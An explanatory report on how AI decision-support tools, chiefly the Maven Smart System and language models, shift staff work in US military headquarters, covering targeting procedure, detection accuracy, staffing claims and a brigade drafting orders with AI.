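# How AI Redistributes Cognitive Work in Military Headquarters, and Where Senior Judgment Enters

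## How a headquarters divides its thinking work

A military headquarters is the organization through which a commander learns what is happening, decides what to do and directs subordinate units. Most of its work is mental, such as reading reports, matching a radar track to a photograph, working out how long a column of trucks needs to cross a river, and drafting orders. The officers and soldiers who do this work for the commander form the staff. Armed forces now give some of this work to artificial intelligence (AI), software that recognizes objects in images, matches records from different sources, summarizes documents and drafts plans. Such software usually serves as a decision-support system, which informs or recommends a decision that a person formally makes. How far a senior officer can still change the result depends on which parts of the thinking the software does and what work that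 leaves to people.

### The staff and its sections

Staffs exist because no commander can take in everything that bears on a battle. The Australian defence scientist Kalloniatis (2018), in *Next Steps in the Fifth Generation Headquarters Concept*, traces the headquarters from Napoleon's time through the Prussian-German general staff and the operations rooms of the world wars to the numbered sections of today. Over that time it grew, oversaw larger operations and took on statistics and mapping. The work is now divided very finely. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, a monograph from the US Army War College, counts 26 roles in *Army Targeting* (2023), the U.S. Army's manual for choosing and attacking targets.

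Five sections of a division or corps headquarters matter most for the cases that follow. The intelligence section (G-2) watches the enemy, estimates what enemy forces can do and identifies the assets the enemy commander cannot do without. The operations section (G-3) turns the commander's wishes into coordinated tasks and authenticates the orders. The fires section handles artillery, rockets and other means of attack. Its head, the fire support coordinator, is the senior artillery commander at that level. The plans section (G-5) plans later operations. The staff judge advocate, the senior military lawyer, makes sure the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement reach every section. Boise State University's *Staff Positions* (2014) notes that Army regulation puts this lawyer on the commander's personal staff.

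None of these officers commands the whole division or corps, although the fire support coordinator does command artillery. Staff officers may issue orders in the commander's name when authorized, according to the U.S. Institute of Peace's *Guide for Participants in Peace, Stability, and Relief Operations*. But the commander, or a senior officer to whom the commander has delegated authority, sets the purpose, priorities, acceptable risk and limits, and gives final approval. In this report, "senior judgment" means those decisions.

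Staffs also divide their work by time horizon. *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (Harrell, 2026), an Army paper on large-scale combat operations, explains that in a US division one cell controls the current fight, another prepares the next one, and the plans cell looks beyond that. The Army's manning tables assign nine people to the plans cell and five to the cell preparing the next fight, in headquarters that can have more than 580 people. Kalloniatis adds that planners have time to reason step by step, while officers running a live operation mostly recognize a situation as similar to earlier ones and act on that similarity, even where their manuals prescribe a shortened version of the planners' method.

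### The targeting cycle

Targeting has its own routine, which the Army sums up as decide, detect, deliver, assess. (Joint headquarters use a six-phase version, described in a Joint Chiefs of Staff student guide.) An enemy artillery battery can serve as the example.

In the decide function, the commander says what the attacks are meant to achieve. The intelligence section supplies the threat analysis, and the fire support coordinator chairs a working group that drafts a list of high-payoff targets, which are enemy assets whose loss would significantly help the friendly plan succeed. The group also drafts the standards a report must meet before anyone may treat what it describes as a target. In the manual's example, cannon artillery may need the battery's position to within 150 metres, while attack aircraft can work with an error of a kilometre. The same report can therefore yield a target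 for the aircraft but only a suspected target for the guns. The commander approves the list and the standards.

To detect the battery, the operations officer directs the search, and the collection manager, who belongs to the intelligence side, assigns sensors to it. A field artillery intelligence officer compares what the sensors find with the list and the standards. If the identification is doubtful, the staff sends another sensor to look. In the delivery step, the operations officer directs a unit to attack, on the advice of the fires staff and under an authority that the commander keeps or delegates. The intelligence section then leads the damage assessment, which may end in a recommendation to attack again and informs the next round of decisions.

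The manual separates target vetting from target validation. Vetting checks whether the intelligence behind a proposed target is accurate, including whether it identifies the right object, in the right place, doing what the file describes. It does not cover legality. Validation checks whether the target fits the commander's guidance and complies with the law of war and the rules of engagement. Both checks depend on records. At division level and above, an intelligence targeting officer maintains the target database, the authoritative record of what a place or object is, while the fire support coordinator, with the intelligence officer and the lawyer, oversees the lists of targets and of protected sites. If a database entry is wrong, a lawyer who relies on it can approve a strike that would be lawful against the building described but is unlawful against the one actually there. The manual therefore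 tells staffs to repeat vetting and validation when new intelligence arrives or the situation changes.

### The military decision-making process

The Army uses a longer procedure, the military decision-making process, for whole operations. The Lightning Press' *Military Decision Making Process*, quoting Army doctrine, defines it as an iterative method for understanding a mission, developing a course of action (one candidate plan) and producing a plan or order. Its seven steps have kept their order since at least *Staff Organization and Operations*, an older U.S. Army manual.

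The process begins when the staff receives a mission from higher headquarters. During mission analysis, the intelligence section leads a study of the enemy, terrain, weather and civilians, and the entire staff contributes. Planners then develop courses of action. During course of action analysis, the staff war-games each one against the enemy's likely responses and marks the points where the commander will have to make a decision. The staff compares the results, the commander approves one course of action, and the staff produces the order. Plans and operations officers write the central annexes, and the operations officer authenticates the complete order.

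In practice, divisions follow this process more loosely. Harrell reports that in training exercises they typically go straight from drafting a course of action to targeting, without a war game. Cells often hand over plans by dropping files in a folder. He recommends a face-to-face briefing instead, partly because the cell receiving the plan sees it fresh and asks about things the original planners no longer notice. The handover therefore also serves as a check on the plan, though no step in the process is called one.

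Staffs without any AI also miss obvious things. Pitts (2025), in *Planning*, describes a battalion rehearsal in Germany for a night attack in which four companies were to follow the same route into a town. When the commander asked for final questions, a company commander asked about the order of march, and the senior officers realized that nobody had set one. The officer who caught the omission was at the edge of the planning effort and would have had to lead soldiers down that road.

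### Thinking spread over people and tools

Researchers call the view behind such observations distributed cognition. It holds that thinking is done by a system of people, tools, records and procedures, not by one mind. Its best-known study is Edwin Hutchins's *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), on ship navigation. As Pfaff summarizes it, Hutchins watched navigation teams and concluded that the calculation of a ship's position does not take place solely in any sailor's head. Crew members combine what they know with instruments and charts, and the chart does part of the reasoning. Pfaff takes a simpler example from Ronald Giere and Barton Moffatt: multiplying two three-digit numbers. Few people can do this mentally, but with pencil and paper a person needs to know only the products of single digits and the order of the steps, because the paper holds the intermediate results.

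Scholars disagree about whether the system as a whole can *know* something. Hutchins and Karin Knorr Cetina, a sociologist who studied physics experiments at CERN, say it can. Giere and Moffatt hold that a system can produce knowledge but only people can possess it. Their view has a practical advantage for a headquarters because it leaves someone to answer for the conclusion. Pfaff also sees a drawback. Nobody in an older staff knew everything, but anyone could find out how a result had been reached. With an opaque model in the chain, an officer may hold a conclusion and answer for it without being able to reconstruct it.

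The Army's doctrinal publication on information, which Pfaff cites, sorts the products of this work into four levels. Data are unprocessed observations. They become information when put into context, and information becomes knowledge when analysis shows what it implies for operations. Knowledge becomes understanding when someone applies it to grasp how the parts of a situation relate, well enough to act. In the artillery example, a forward observer's report of muzzle flashes is data. The report becomes information when it is plotted on a map beside the friendly advance. The headquarters has knowledge when the intelligence section adds intercepted signals and concludes that a battery is active there and threatens the advance. Understanding includes why the battery is there, what the enemy will do once it is gone, and whether destroying it is worth the ammunition.

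Four kinds of contributor move the work up this ladder. When applied to equipment, "remember", "notice" and "infer" are shorthand for jobs that a person would otherwise have to do.

| Bearer | Job | Example |
|---|---|---|
| People | Infer and decide | An analyst concludes that scattered reports describe one battery; the commander decides whether to attack it |
| Sensors | Notice | A weapons-locating radar detects incoming shells and traces them back to the gun |
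| Databases | Remember | The target database keeps the identity of a building after the analyst who established it has moved to another post |
| Algorithms | Calculate and sort | Weaponeering software estimates which munition will produce a desired effect on a given target |

The practice in the last row predates the current wave of AI. The U.S. Army's targeting manual refers to a standard weaponeering program and has staffs convert the commander's desired effects into default values in their automated systems. A default is an earlier decision that the software repeats. It saves officers from making the same decision repeatedly, but it still applies after the reasons for it have lapsed, unless somebody remembers to change it.

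### How classifiers and language models produce their outputs

Militaries commonly use two kinds of AI model. The first, a classifier, assigns an input, such as an image, to a category, usually with a score. Its makers collect many images that people have labelled "tank", "truck" or "neither", and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels often enough, so no one has to write rules for recognizing a tank. Given a new image, the model computes a score for each category, such as 0.86 for tank, 0.10 for truck and 0.04 for neither. Someone also sets a threshold, the score above which the system shows or lists a detection. In this example, the analyst would see a tank detection on the screen if the threshold were 0.80 but not if it were 0.90, even though the image and the model are the same.

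A high score means that an image resembles the training images. The resemblance can come from something irrelevant that happened to accompany tanks in those images, and Pfaff warns that the score loses its value when the battlefield differs from the training data. A person can check a detection by opening the image and looking, which Pfaff calls straightforward in concept and difficult in practice. One difficulty is that an analyst who inspects every detection uses up much of the time the classifier saved. A blurred image or a good decoy may also fool the analyst as well as the model.

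A language model is trained on text to produce likely continuations. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, given the prompt and what it has already written. It selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. This is how it produces summaries, answers and draft orders. The method naturally produces fluent text, but whether that text is correct depends on how much the training, the documents supplied and any attached tools constrain it. Kalloniatis cites a 2015 Google chatbot that could add two and two but gave "seventy-two" for ten minus two, because the first sum was common in text and the second was not. Today's models do far harder mathematics, but Pfaff notes that a planning system with no means of calculating terrain effects or movement rates will guess them, and a reader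 cannot tell a guessed march time from a calculated one by looking at it.

An officer can recalculate a plan's march time and check whether it contains an order of march or sends two units over one bridge at the same hour. These checks cannot show that the plan is good. Harrell quotes the usual standard, "whether the plan facilitates effective action in the face of unforeseen events", but nobody can apply it before the events. Even afterwards the outcome is weak evidence because, as Pfaff points out, a plan that failed may have been the best one available, and a plan that worked may have rested on a coincidence in the data. Officers who judge a machine's draft therefore tend to rely on whether it agrees with their own experience, which favours drafts that repeat what they already believe.

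### Puzzles and mysteries

Pfaff sorts the work using the distinction between puzzles and mysteries in John Kay and Mervyn King's book *Radical Uncertainty*. A puzzle, such as identifying a vehicle type or matching a signal to a known transmitter, has a right answer, and more data or computing power often brings it closer. A mystery concerns matters such as intent, deception and how an enemy will adapt. More data may help with a mystery but does not resolve it, and people may be unable to tell when they have found the answer. Pfaff adds that more relevant information can sometimes widen the range of probabilities.

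Real tasks mix puzzles and mysteries, so a headquarters cannot simply give the puzzles to classifiers and the mysteries to people. In Pfaff's opening scenario, a model flags a group of armoured vehicles as spaced too widely for defence and too irregularly for attack. The alert presents the staff with both a puzzle, where the vehicles are, and a mystery, whether they are a feint or a screen for something more valuable such as air defences. The type of software does not determine which work it gets either. In 2018 Kalloniatis proposed using mainly rule-based systems, which encode logic that people have written down, for planning, and reserving pattern-finding systems mainly for current operations. He mentions critics who thought the reverse might be better. Staffs now use language models, which are pattern-finding systems, to draft plans.

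### The claim to be tested

Pfaff's central claim is that AI changes who or what does a staff's thinking work, as well as making the staff faster, so that people spend less time assembling a picture of the battle and more time interpreting it, judging risk and deciding. His leading example is a corps targeting cell in which 20 people did work that had once taken many more. He also proposes measures of "fit" for judging the new arrangement.

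Software that moves work, rather than just speeding it up, changes who can catch a mistake. If it only saved time, the same people would make the same judgments, and the old checks would still work at the faster pace. But consider an analyst who used to search images for artillery and now sees only the detections that a classifier scores above a threshold. The model now does part of the searching, and whoever set the threshold, perhaps an engineer months ago, made part of the decision about how much risk to accept. A commander who wants to know why the staff missed a battery therefore needs to ask someone other than the analyst.

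Pfaff describes the staff before AI as a set of slow, sequential sections that correlate everything by hand. He calls this picture an "intentional straw man", since the Army had already modernized much of the work. Almost any software would look like a major change by comparison, so a fairer baseline is a staff that already had databases, weaponeering programs and default settings, and that skipped war games and forgot the order of march.

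## A US corps targeting cell and the Maven Smart System

The 20-person targeting cell in Pfaff's leading example belongs to the XVIII Airborne Corps, a US Army headquarters in North Carolina that deploys at short notice. It uses the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system that puts sensor data on one map, marks possible targets with image classifiers and carries strike requests from the analyst to the firing unit. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes how the corps and its contractors built the system. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and engineers and watched a development exercise in June 2023.

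### From drone video to artillery

Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to help intelligence analysts. Drones in Iraq and Afghanistan had recorded more video than analysts could watch, and some of it was never reviewed, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Deputy Defense Secretary Bob Work created the team and put Drew Cukor, a Marine intelligence colonel, in charge. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data-integration company Palantir became the main industry partner.

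Maven's first algorithms were erratic. They labelled clouds as flying school buses and, in Afghanistan in 2018, mistook trees for people, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), The Economist's review of Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*.

The Army at first assigned a military intelligence brigade to the project. Cukor wanted to connect intelligence with operations, and he found allies in Lieutenant General Erik Kurilla, who commanded the XVIII Airborne Corps, and Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, its fire support coordinator. Probasco reports that this shift caused friction because it took money and technology from intelligence analysis and gave them to the artillery. The shift also turned the software from an aid for finding objects in video into a system for passing target information from a sensor to a weapon.

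The corps developed that system through Scarlet Dragon, an exercise series it has run quarterly since 2020, according to Breaking Defense (2026). The exercises start with simulations and end with live fire at practice targets. Engineers work on a 90-day cycle timed to the exercises, so soldiers soon find out whether a change has helped. Kurilla judged progress by how efficiently the corps handled targets and paid little attention to software milestones, which left the developers free to change course.

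In 2020 the corps' soldiers struck a target that an AI program had found, a first for the Army according to a Bloomberg report excerpted in OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024). The program scanned satellite images and proposed a decommissioned tank as a target, the soldiers confirmed it, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. Brigadier General John Cogbill, the corps' deputy commander, told a conference in August 2024 that the first "digital target pass" had taken 743 minutes, more than 12 hours, and that it now took less than one minute, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. (His target was an inflatable tank, so he may have meant a different shot from the 2020 strike.) If a "digital target pass" is the transfer of target data from sensor to shooter, as the term suggests, then much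 of the time saved came from better connections between units rather than faster recognition of tanks.

### One target through the system

Suppose the target is an enemy rocket launcher parked beside a road. The sequence below combines CSIS's description of the Pentagon's demonstrations with Probasco's account of the corps. Other headquarters may arrange the steps differently.

The launcher first appears as a small shape in a satellite image. Before Maven, an artillery staff could not easily get such images, and analysts consulted several disconnected systems, sometimes using printouts from terminals in different places. Maven combines the feeds on one map. Manson reported that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed 179 data sources into it in 2024.

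An image analyst used to search the whole picture. Now a classifier scans it and draws a yellow box around each possible target, and the analyst accepts or rejects the label. The Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* describes one such Maven tool as an aid that saves image analysts time but does not replace them. In one case, American forces were about to launch a drone strike when a shepherd walked into view, and an analyst took 40 seconds to notice him. The Maven team later ran the same video through its software, which detected him in less than a second.

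Someone then has to connect the box with other evidence, such as radio emissions from the same place or an informant's report. Cukor said in March 2026 that people used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering such data and 3 percent analysing it, though this sounds more like a founder's impression than a measurement. Maven now proposes the match. The Economist's *Intelligence software led to military targeting machines* gives the example of an Iranian who mentions on Telegram, a messaging service, that a missile launcher has just driven past the house. Maven can correlate the post with satellite data on emissions from Iranian military radios. An analyst must still judge whether the post and the emissions concern the same vehicle.

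Staff officers used to move the launcher's details from one program to another to nominate it as a target. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that people had moved detections by hand through eight or nine systems. In Maven, a user selects the box and continues the nomination on the same screen. The map outlines schools, hospitals and other no-strike zones in blue, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a news summary of Bloomberg's reporting. The old transfers wasted time and allowed copying errors, but each one also gave another person a reason to look at the record.

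O'Callaghan told Breaking Defense in early 2021 that the software helped assess how important a target was to the enemy's plan and whether it was worth an expensive precision weapon. It could also use reports of where the enemy was absent, which analysts had previously lacked the time to study. Judging a target's worth depends on the commander's priorities, so the software is already informing senior judgment at this step.

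The next step is to match munitions to targets. Fires staff used to do this largely by hand, with software to estimate the effects. A recommendation algorithm now proposes the available aircraft and launchers and ranks them by criteria that someone other than the user set. The user compares the options by time to strike, distance and fuel, and still makes the choice.

Maven then routes the request up the chain of command, where staffs once sought permission manually. The commander or a delegate approves or refuses it. Lawyers also review targets, but a former American commander told The Economist that they explain the consequences and that "the ultimate lawyer is the commander". Little human work may remain after approval. In May 2026, Palantir representatives told the defence publisher Janes that parts of the company's platform can automatically connect a sensor to a weapon once an operator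 approves the target (Rozouvan, *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*). In trials, a soldier gave that approval over a phone or tablet link.

After the strike, the user watches its effects through the same feeds. The Economist reports that Maven assesses the damage, but in Probasco's account analysts do this and the system stores their assessments.

Language models were added to this process later. A former Maven technology chief told Manson that they help analysts interpret an adversary's intent, suggest courses of action and find patterns across thousands of detections. The model has been Claude, made by the AI company Anthropic. The Economist says Claude has no role in identifying objects. An unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produces Maven's image models, told Manson that language models had made targeting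 five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that capacity had risen from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000, and that the ability to cross-check them was eroding.

### Three layers of data around one object

The matching step works only if software can recognize when records from different sources refer to the same thing. O'Callaghan's approach, set out in an unpublished 2024 manuscript that Pfaff summarizes, sorts a headquarters' data into three layers that roughly correspond to the strategic, operational and tactical levels of war.

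| Layer | What it holds | In the launcher example |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational | Slow-changing reference data: maps, strategic intelligence, logistics networks, contracts, policy | The road network and the enemy's doctrine for using rockets |
| Contextual | Operational, intelligence, supply and public information that gives events a meaning | The launcher's parent unit, its likely task, the state of friendly ammunition |
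| Situational | Current data from sensors, weapons and operators | This morning's image, the radio emissions, the weather |

An ontology links the layers. In computing, an ontology is a set of concepts and categories with defined relationships between them. A simple one might have the categories "launcher", "unit", "place" and "report", and the relationships "belongs to", "is located at" and "describes". The headquarters then creates one object for a particular launcher. When an intercepted radio message about the launcher arrives, the software links it to that object. Under older practice, the message might have stayed in a folder of signals intelligence. Intelligence agencies call this object-based production, and Pfaff compares the object to a bucket that collects information from every layer. An officer who opens the launcher's record can see the image, the intercept, the parent unit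 and any earlier strike together.

Pfaff also describes the data as "entangled", meaning that records are linked so that related ones can change as new information arrives. In a headquarters, these links spread corrections quickly. Computer scientists first developed entanglement to protect against tampering, because anyone who altered one record would have to alter others and would be easier to detect.

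Shared objects can also spread mistakes. If the software attaches the intercept to the wrong launcher, the threat estimate, the target nomination and the ranking of weapons may all use the false link. This is error propagation, in which a mistake in one product passes into later products that rely on it. Staffs with paper files had the same problem, but a second section that kept its own file sometimes had a conflicting entry to compare. With a shared object, staffs lose that comparison unless the system preserves the object's provenance, the recorded path from a product back to its original sources, with their dates and the changes made on the way.

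Errors in the foundational layer may last longest. Its data change slowly, and everything else depends on them. A targeting cell under time pressure works mainly with the situational layer and has little reason to reopen a reference entry that another office made years earlier. O'Callaghan's design makes such an entry easier to find, but someone still has to be assigned to check it.

### Detection accuracy and terrain

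The best-known accuracy figures for Maven come from Bloomberg's reporting in 2024. In tests, the system correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts working with the corps. Its training data emphasized deserts, and its success rate dropped elsewhere. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, which cites these figures, does not explain how the testers counted false alarms.

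That omission matters because an analyst who reviews the yellow boxes can remove false alarms but must search the image again to find an object the classifier missed. Suppose the percentages are detection rates and 100 launchers are spread evenly over a set of images. Maven would find 60, and analysts who searched every image would find 84. But if the analysts had time for only a tenth of the images, they would find about eight. Maven could therefore be a large improvement for a headquarters with too few analysts, despite its lower detection rate. The satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one person would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery.

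Manson's book gives more recent figures, although the review that reports them does not date the tests. Models that succeeded 70 percent of the time in Afghanistan succeeded only 30 percent of the time in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. In Ukraine, the algorithms performed poorly with snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. Training one algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labelled images, so a new theatre of war can require collecting and labelling more images. In 2021 and 2022, the Maven team cut more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use in Ukraine.

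False alarms were a separate burden. Long after Maven arrived in Ukraine, it still produced ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed. At that rate, a 20-by-20-kilometre area would yield 4,000 false detections. Raising the detection threshold would remove some of them, but it would also remove some real launchers.

None of these numbers describes the models in use today. CSIS writes that Maven's performance has by all accounts improved dramatically since 2024, but gives no accuracy figure. The older results still show that accuracy depends strongly on surroundings. A headquarters about to move from Afghanistan to the Philippines could not have learned from a single average that accuracy might fall. A commander therefore needs to know the system's validated operating conditions, meaning the terrain, weather, sensors, enemy behaviour and tasks for which testing has shown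 that it works.

Probasco recounts that the corps' soldiers saw an algorithm get worse as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it. In other cases, operators who noticed a loss of accuracy switched the algorithms off. To notice the loss, they had to know roughly what a correct picture would look like. People who have searched many images themselves have that knowledge, but a cell that only reviews the algorithm's boxes may gradually lose it.

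### Twenty people, two thousand or one-tenth

The corps became famous for a claim about its staffing. Probasco wrote in 2024 that it had matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, widely regarded as the most efficient in US military history. The corps' cell had roughly 20 people, she wrote, whereas the Iraq cell "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members". The claim has become firmer as it has been repeated. Army Times reported the same month that 20 soldiers had managed the same workload. In July 2026, *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco 2026) stated that a team of 20 had accomplished what had once required 2,000. Pfaff, who watched the corps' experiments for four years and cites the 2024 report, writes only that the earlier cell needed "significantly more people".

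The original sentence may compare two different things. Twenty is the size of a cell, but the 2,000 may include staff who worked elsewhere, such as image analysts at another headquarters, since a cell can "benefit" from their work too. Probasco gives no breakdown of the 2,000 and does not define the performance that the corps matched, which could have been the time per target, the number of targets or something else.

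The settings also differed. The 2003 cell worked in a real invasion, over a wide area and against an enemy who moved and hid. The corps fired at practice targets in an exercise it had scheduled itself, so there were no real casualties to assess and a wrong identification had little consequence. Some of the gain since 2003 probably did not come from AI, because networks, databases and access to satellite images would have improved without it. Only a comparison with a recent staff doing the same task without Maven could separate these effects.

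Part of the work has also moved out of the cell, to people who may not be counted among the 20. Probasco identified at least 21 software and AI companies that took part, and her interviews suggested there might be as many as 70. One contractor, ECS Federal, recruited and managed the others, and another, MORSE Corporation, tested the software continuously. Palantir engineers sat beside soldiers in exercises and went with the corps on deployments. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency makes image models, which depend on people who label thousands of pictures. *Fighting with Live Data* describes teams of software developers and data specialists that the corps has formed, and one of their products displays battle damage.

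A full count might still favour Maven. Many headquarters can use a model once engineers have trained it, so each cell accounts for only a small share of the engineers' time, whereas many of the 2003 staff presumably worked only on that war. But a headquarters that based its own staffing on the 20-person figure would be assuming that it could still reach all these outside workers in wartime, over networks that an enemy will try to cut.

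O'Callaghan has since given a more modest figure. According to The Economist, writing in about mid-March 2026, he said on a recent podcast that a classified study had looked at planning an operation on the scale of the Iraq war, and that military staff using Palantir's system could do the planning with one-tenth of the manpower. He added that the figure would have improved since. The Economist does not name the podcast, and it cannot be the Army War College's War Room (2026) episode in which O'Callaghan discussed Maven, because that is dated May 1. One-tenth and one-hundredth may both be correct, since planning a whole operation involves far more than running a targeting cell. But outsiders cannot check a classified study, and O'Callaghan led the system's development.

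Bloomberg's 2024 reporting describes a still smaller gain. One targeting officer estimated that he could sign off on 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it, or 45 seconds each instead of two minutes. This less than threefold improvement is one person's estimate, but it at least compares the same kind of work with and without the software. Signing off also takes more human judgment than any other step, so one would expect a smaller gain there than in searching or copying.

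Probasco reports that in 2024 the corps's leaders had a higher goal of using Maven to reach 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour. The figure counts decisions to dismiss a target as well as decisions to strike one, so it is not a forecast of 1,000 strikes. She does not claim that the corps had reached this goal.

### The system's spread in 2026

By 2026 Maven had long been used outside the corps. Kurilla took it with him when he became head of Central Command, and US forces used it in the campaign against Iran that began on February 28, 2026. NATO forces also use it. Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and CSIS estimates roughly 80,000 a year later, based on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months.

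On March 9, 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg announced in a memo that Maven would become a programme of record, a formally approved acquisition programme with a place in the Pentagon's budget. That status ended an uncertainty Probasco had noted in 2024, when the corps' version relied largely on experimental money and some companies worked on it at a loss. Feinberg also moved Maven's oversight to the Chief Digital and AI Office. The budget request for fiscal year 2027 includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system, the Joint Fires Network.

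Longer-term funding did not keep the software stable. In 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused contract language that would have allowed "any lawful use" of Claude. The label requires Pentagon vendors to remove Claude from their military products. Anthropic challenged the designation in court. Staffs that have learned which mistakes one language model tends to make cannot assume its replacement will make the same ones.

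Maven's uses have spread beyond targeting. Cogbill said in 2024 that the corps was exploring whether the same approach could show commanders their supply chains and let them test how logistics would affect an operation. The War Room episode lists logistics and disaster relief among its existing applications. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose similar systems for resupplying artillery units with ammunition and for planning daily air sorties, which now follows a 72-hour cycle. They found that the main obstacle was access to data. Individual units keep much of it, including ammunition counts, in PowerPoint slides and their own spreadsheets, and someone has to extract it before software can calculate when a battery will run out of rockets.

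The Army is also bringing Maven into its training and education (U.S. Army, *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system*). The Pentagon's AI chief said in September that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems the military used to analyse data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*).

The Marine Corps went furthest in opening access. Until the autumn of 2026, only certain Marine commands could use Maven, and only on a secret-level network. Under an October 1 agreement, all commands, including the reserves, can get accounts on any network they are authorized to use (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). About 5,500 Marines used the system in the month before an August training summit. The service has also replaced its manual process for filing situation reports with a Maven application, so Marines now write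 reports in the system as well as read them.

The Marine Corps has put training materials online and encouraged each command to appoint someone to lead the system's introduction. An implementation plan will follow separately. The XVIII Airborne Corps, by contrast, learned the system through exercises every few months, with engineers in the room who could repair an algorithm when the weather changed. A reserve unit with a new account will probably have neither the regular exercises nor the engineers, and its members may not know when to switch off a detection model.

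## An Army brigade staff that wrote its orders with AI

Maven's classifiers work on images, but a planning staff works mostly with text, so the AI it uses is mainly language models. In April 2026 the 3rd Mobile Brigade of the 101st Airborne Division took such tools to the Joint Readiness Training Center at Fort Polk, Louisiana, where visiting brigades fight a resident opposing force nicknamed Geronimo. Three captains on its staff, Lajeunesse, Palazini and Tulskie (2026), report in *Artificial Staff, Human Command* that the brigade produced three complete operations orders there, each in roughly 23 hours. West Point's Modern War Institute published their article the same month. Their commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, gave reporters his own account in June, and Wright (2026) provides the transcript in *3rd Mobile Brigade Combat Team, 101st Airborne Division Continuous Transformation*.

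### The one-third/two-thirds rule

The Army expects a headquarters to use no more than a third of the time before an operation for its own planning and to leave the rest to the units below it. *Training Battalions to Fight and Win in LSCO* (large-scale combat operations) gives the timeline that the training centre's coaches recommend for a 72-hour battle period (Garlick and Devine, 2025). The brigade issues its order within 24 hours, leaving subordinate units 48 hours to plan and rehearse. If each battalion and company then applies the same rule, a late brigade order leaves less time for every unit below.

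| | Brigade order after 24 hours | Brigade order after 36 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Battalion's planning time | 16 hours | 12 hours |
| Company's planning time | about 11 hours | 8 hours |
| Time left for platoons | about 21 hours | 16 hours |

A brigade that finishes 12 hours late therefore leaves each platoon with about five fewer hours to prepare. By this standard, 23 hours is an hour early. The captains say most brigade staffs do significantly worse at a training centre. That is plausible, but the comparison is undemanding, since Pitts found that the staffs he observed had just formed and were going through the planning process for the first or second time.

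Garlick and Devine also say the rule breaks down when a division changes a brigade's task less than 12 hours before the brigade must act, which often happens in simulated division exercises. Under the rule, the brigade would have to issue a plan in under four hours, which they think even the best brigades would struggle to do. They want battalions to rehearse standard manoeuvres that a commander can order with one word over the radio. With so little time, a drill the soldiers already know would probably help more than faster drafting.

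### From the division's order to the brigade's

Bell says his personnel, intelligence, operations and logistics sections each built a bot by "training" a language model on doctrine and the brigade's own formats. DefenseScoop's *101st Airborne unit put ‘steel’ between soldiers and the breach* (2026) describes this as feeding doctrine into the models, so the sections probably gave existing models documents to consult and did not retrain the models.

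When the division's order arrived, officers loaded it into a tool that listed the order's stated and implied tasks, along with constraints, command relationships and deadlines. They checked the list and sent the battalions a warning order, an early notice that lets units start preparing. The captains say this took no more than an hour, and Bell says it took less than half an hour.

Another tool turned the documents into a structured draft for mission analysis. Officers still had to validate the essential tasks, assumptions and risks, but the operations officer brought a working draft to the briefing instead of marked-up notes. The intelligence section's bot also processed more than 25,000 spot reports from drone sensors in ten days, or about one every 35 seconds. A small section could not have read them all, so it depended on the bot for much of what it noticed. Neither Bell nor the captains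 say how often the bot misread or dropped a report.

The plans officer, Bell and the operations officer developed courses of action by hand at the map instead of asking the tools for them. Bell said that language models "don't really understand three-dimensional space". The captains' reason was one of principle. At this stage a headquarters decides where to mass its forces and what the reserve will do, and they regard those decisions as work for the commander and staff under Army doctrine. If models get better at reasoning about terrain, which could happen soon, Bell's reason will weaken but the captains' will not. War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff* reports that software produced mostly workable courses of action in a test at Nellis Air Force Base. The Army Research Laboratory has also built an experimental generator, according to DVIDS's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration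 to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*.

Once the officers had a concept, they used AI to write it up. In the twelfth hour of one planning cycle, a transcription tool recorded the plans officer talking through a complex defence for 20 minutes while the intelligence and fire support officers added details. Thirty minutes later, the staff had a first draft of the order in the Army's format. The captains consider this the most important use they found, because planners think aloud and some of the commander's meaning gets lost when another officer turns it into formal prose. But an order also has places for details that a speaker may skip, such as the name of every line and checkpoint, and a language model can invent plausible ones to fill the gaps.

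AI tools also drafted the timelines and the synchronization matrix, a table of which unit does what and when. Every change to a plan forces changes in these products, and staffs usually spend much of their energy keeping them consistent. The executive officer used AI to generate awkward questions for the staff, such as what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through 30 minutes early.

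Bell says the staff used the time it saved to war-game for a little over four hours on average. It could test several branches (plans for events that depart from the main plan) and sequels (plans for the operation that follows). Harrell found that divisions usually skip the war game in exercises, so four hours would be a real change. Bell worked on the concepts at the map and wrote his own intent, but neither account gives the number of hours he personally gained. The brigade kept AI out of selecting the decisive operation, authorizing fires, accepting risk and signing orders.

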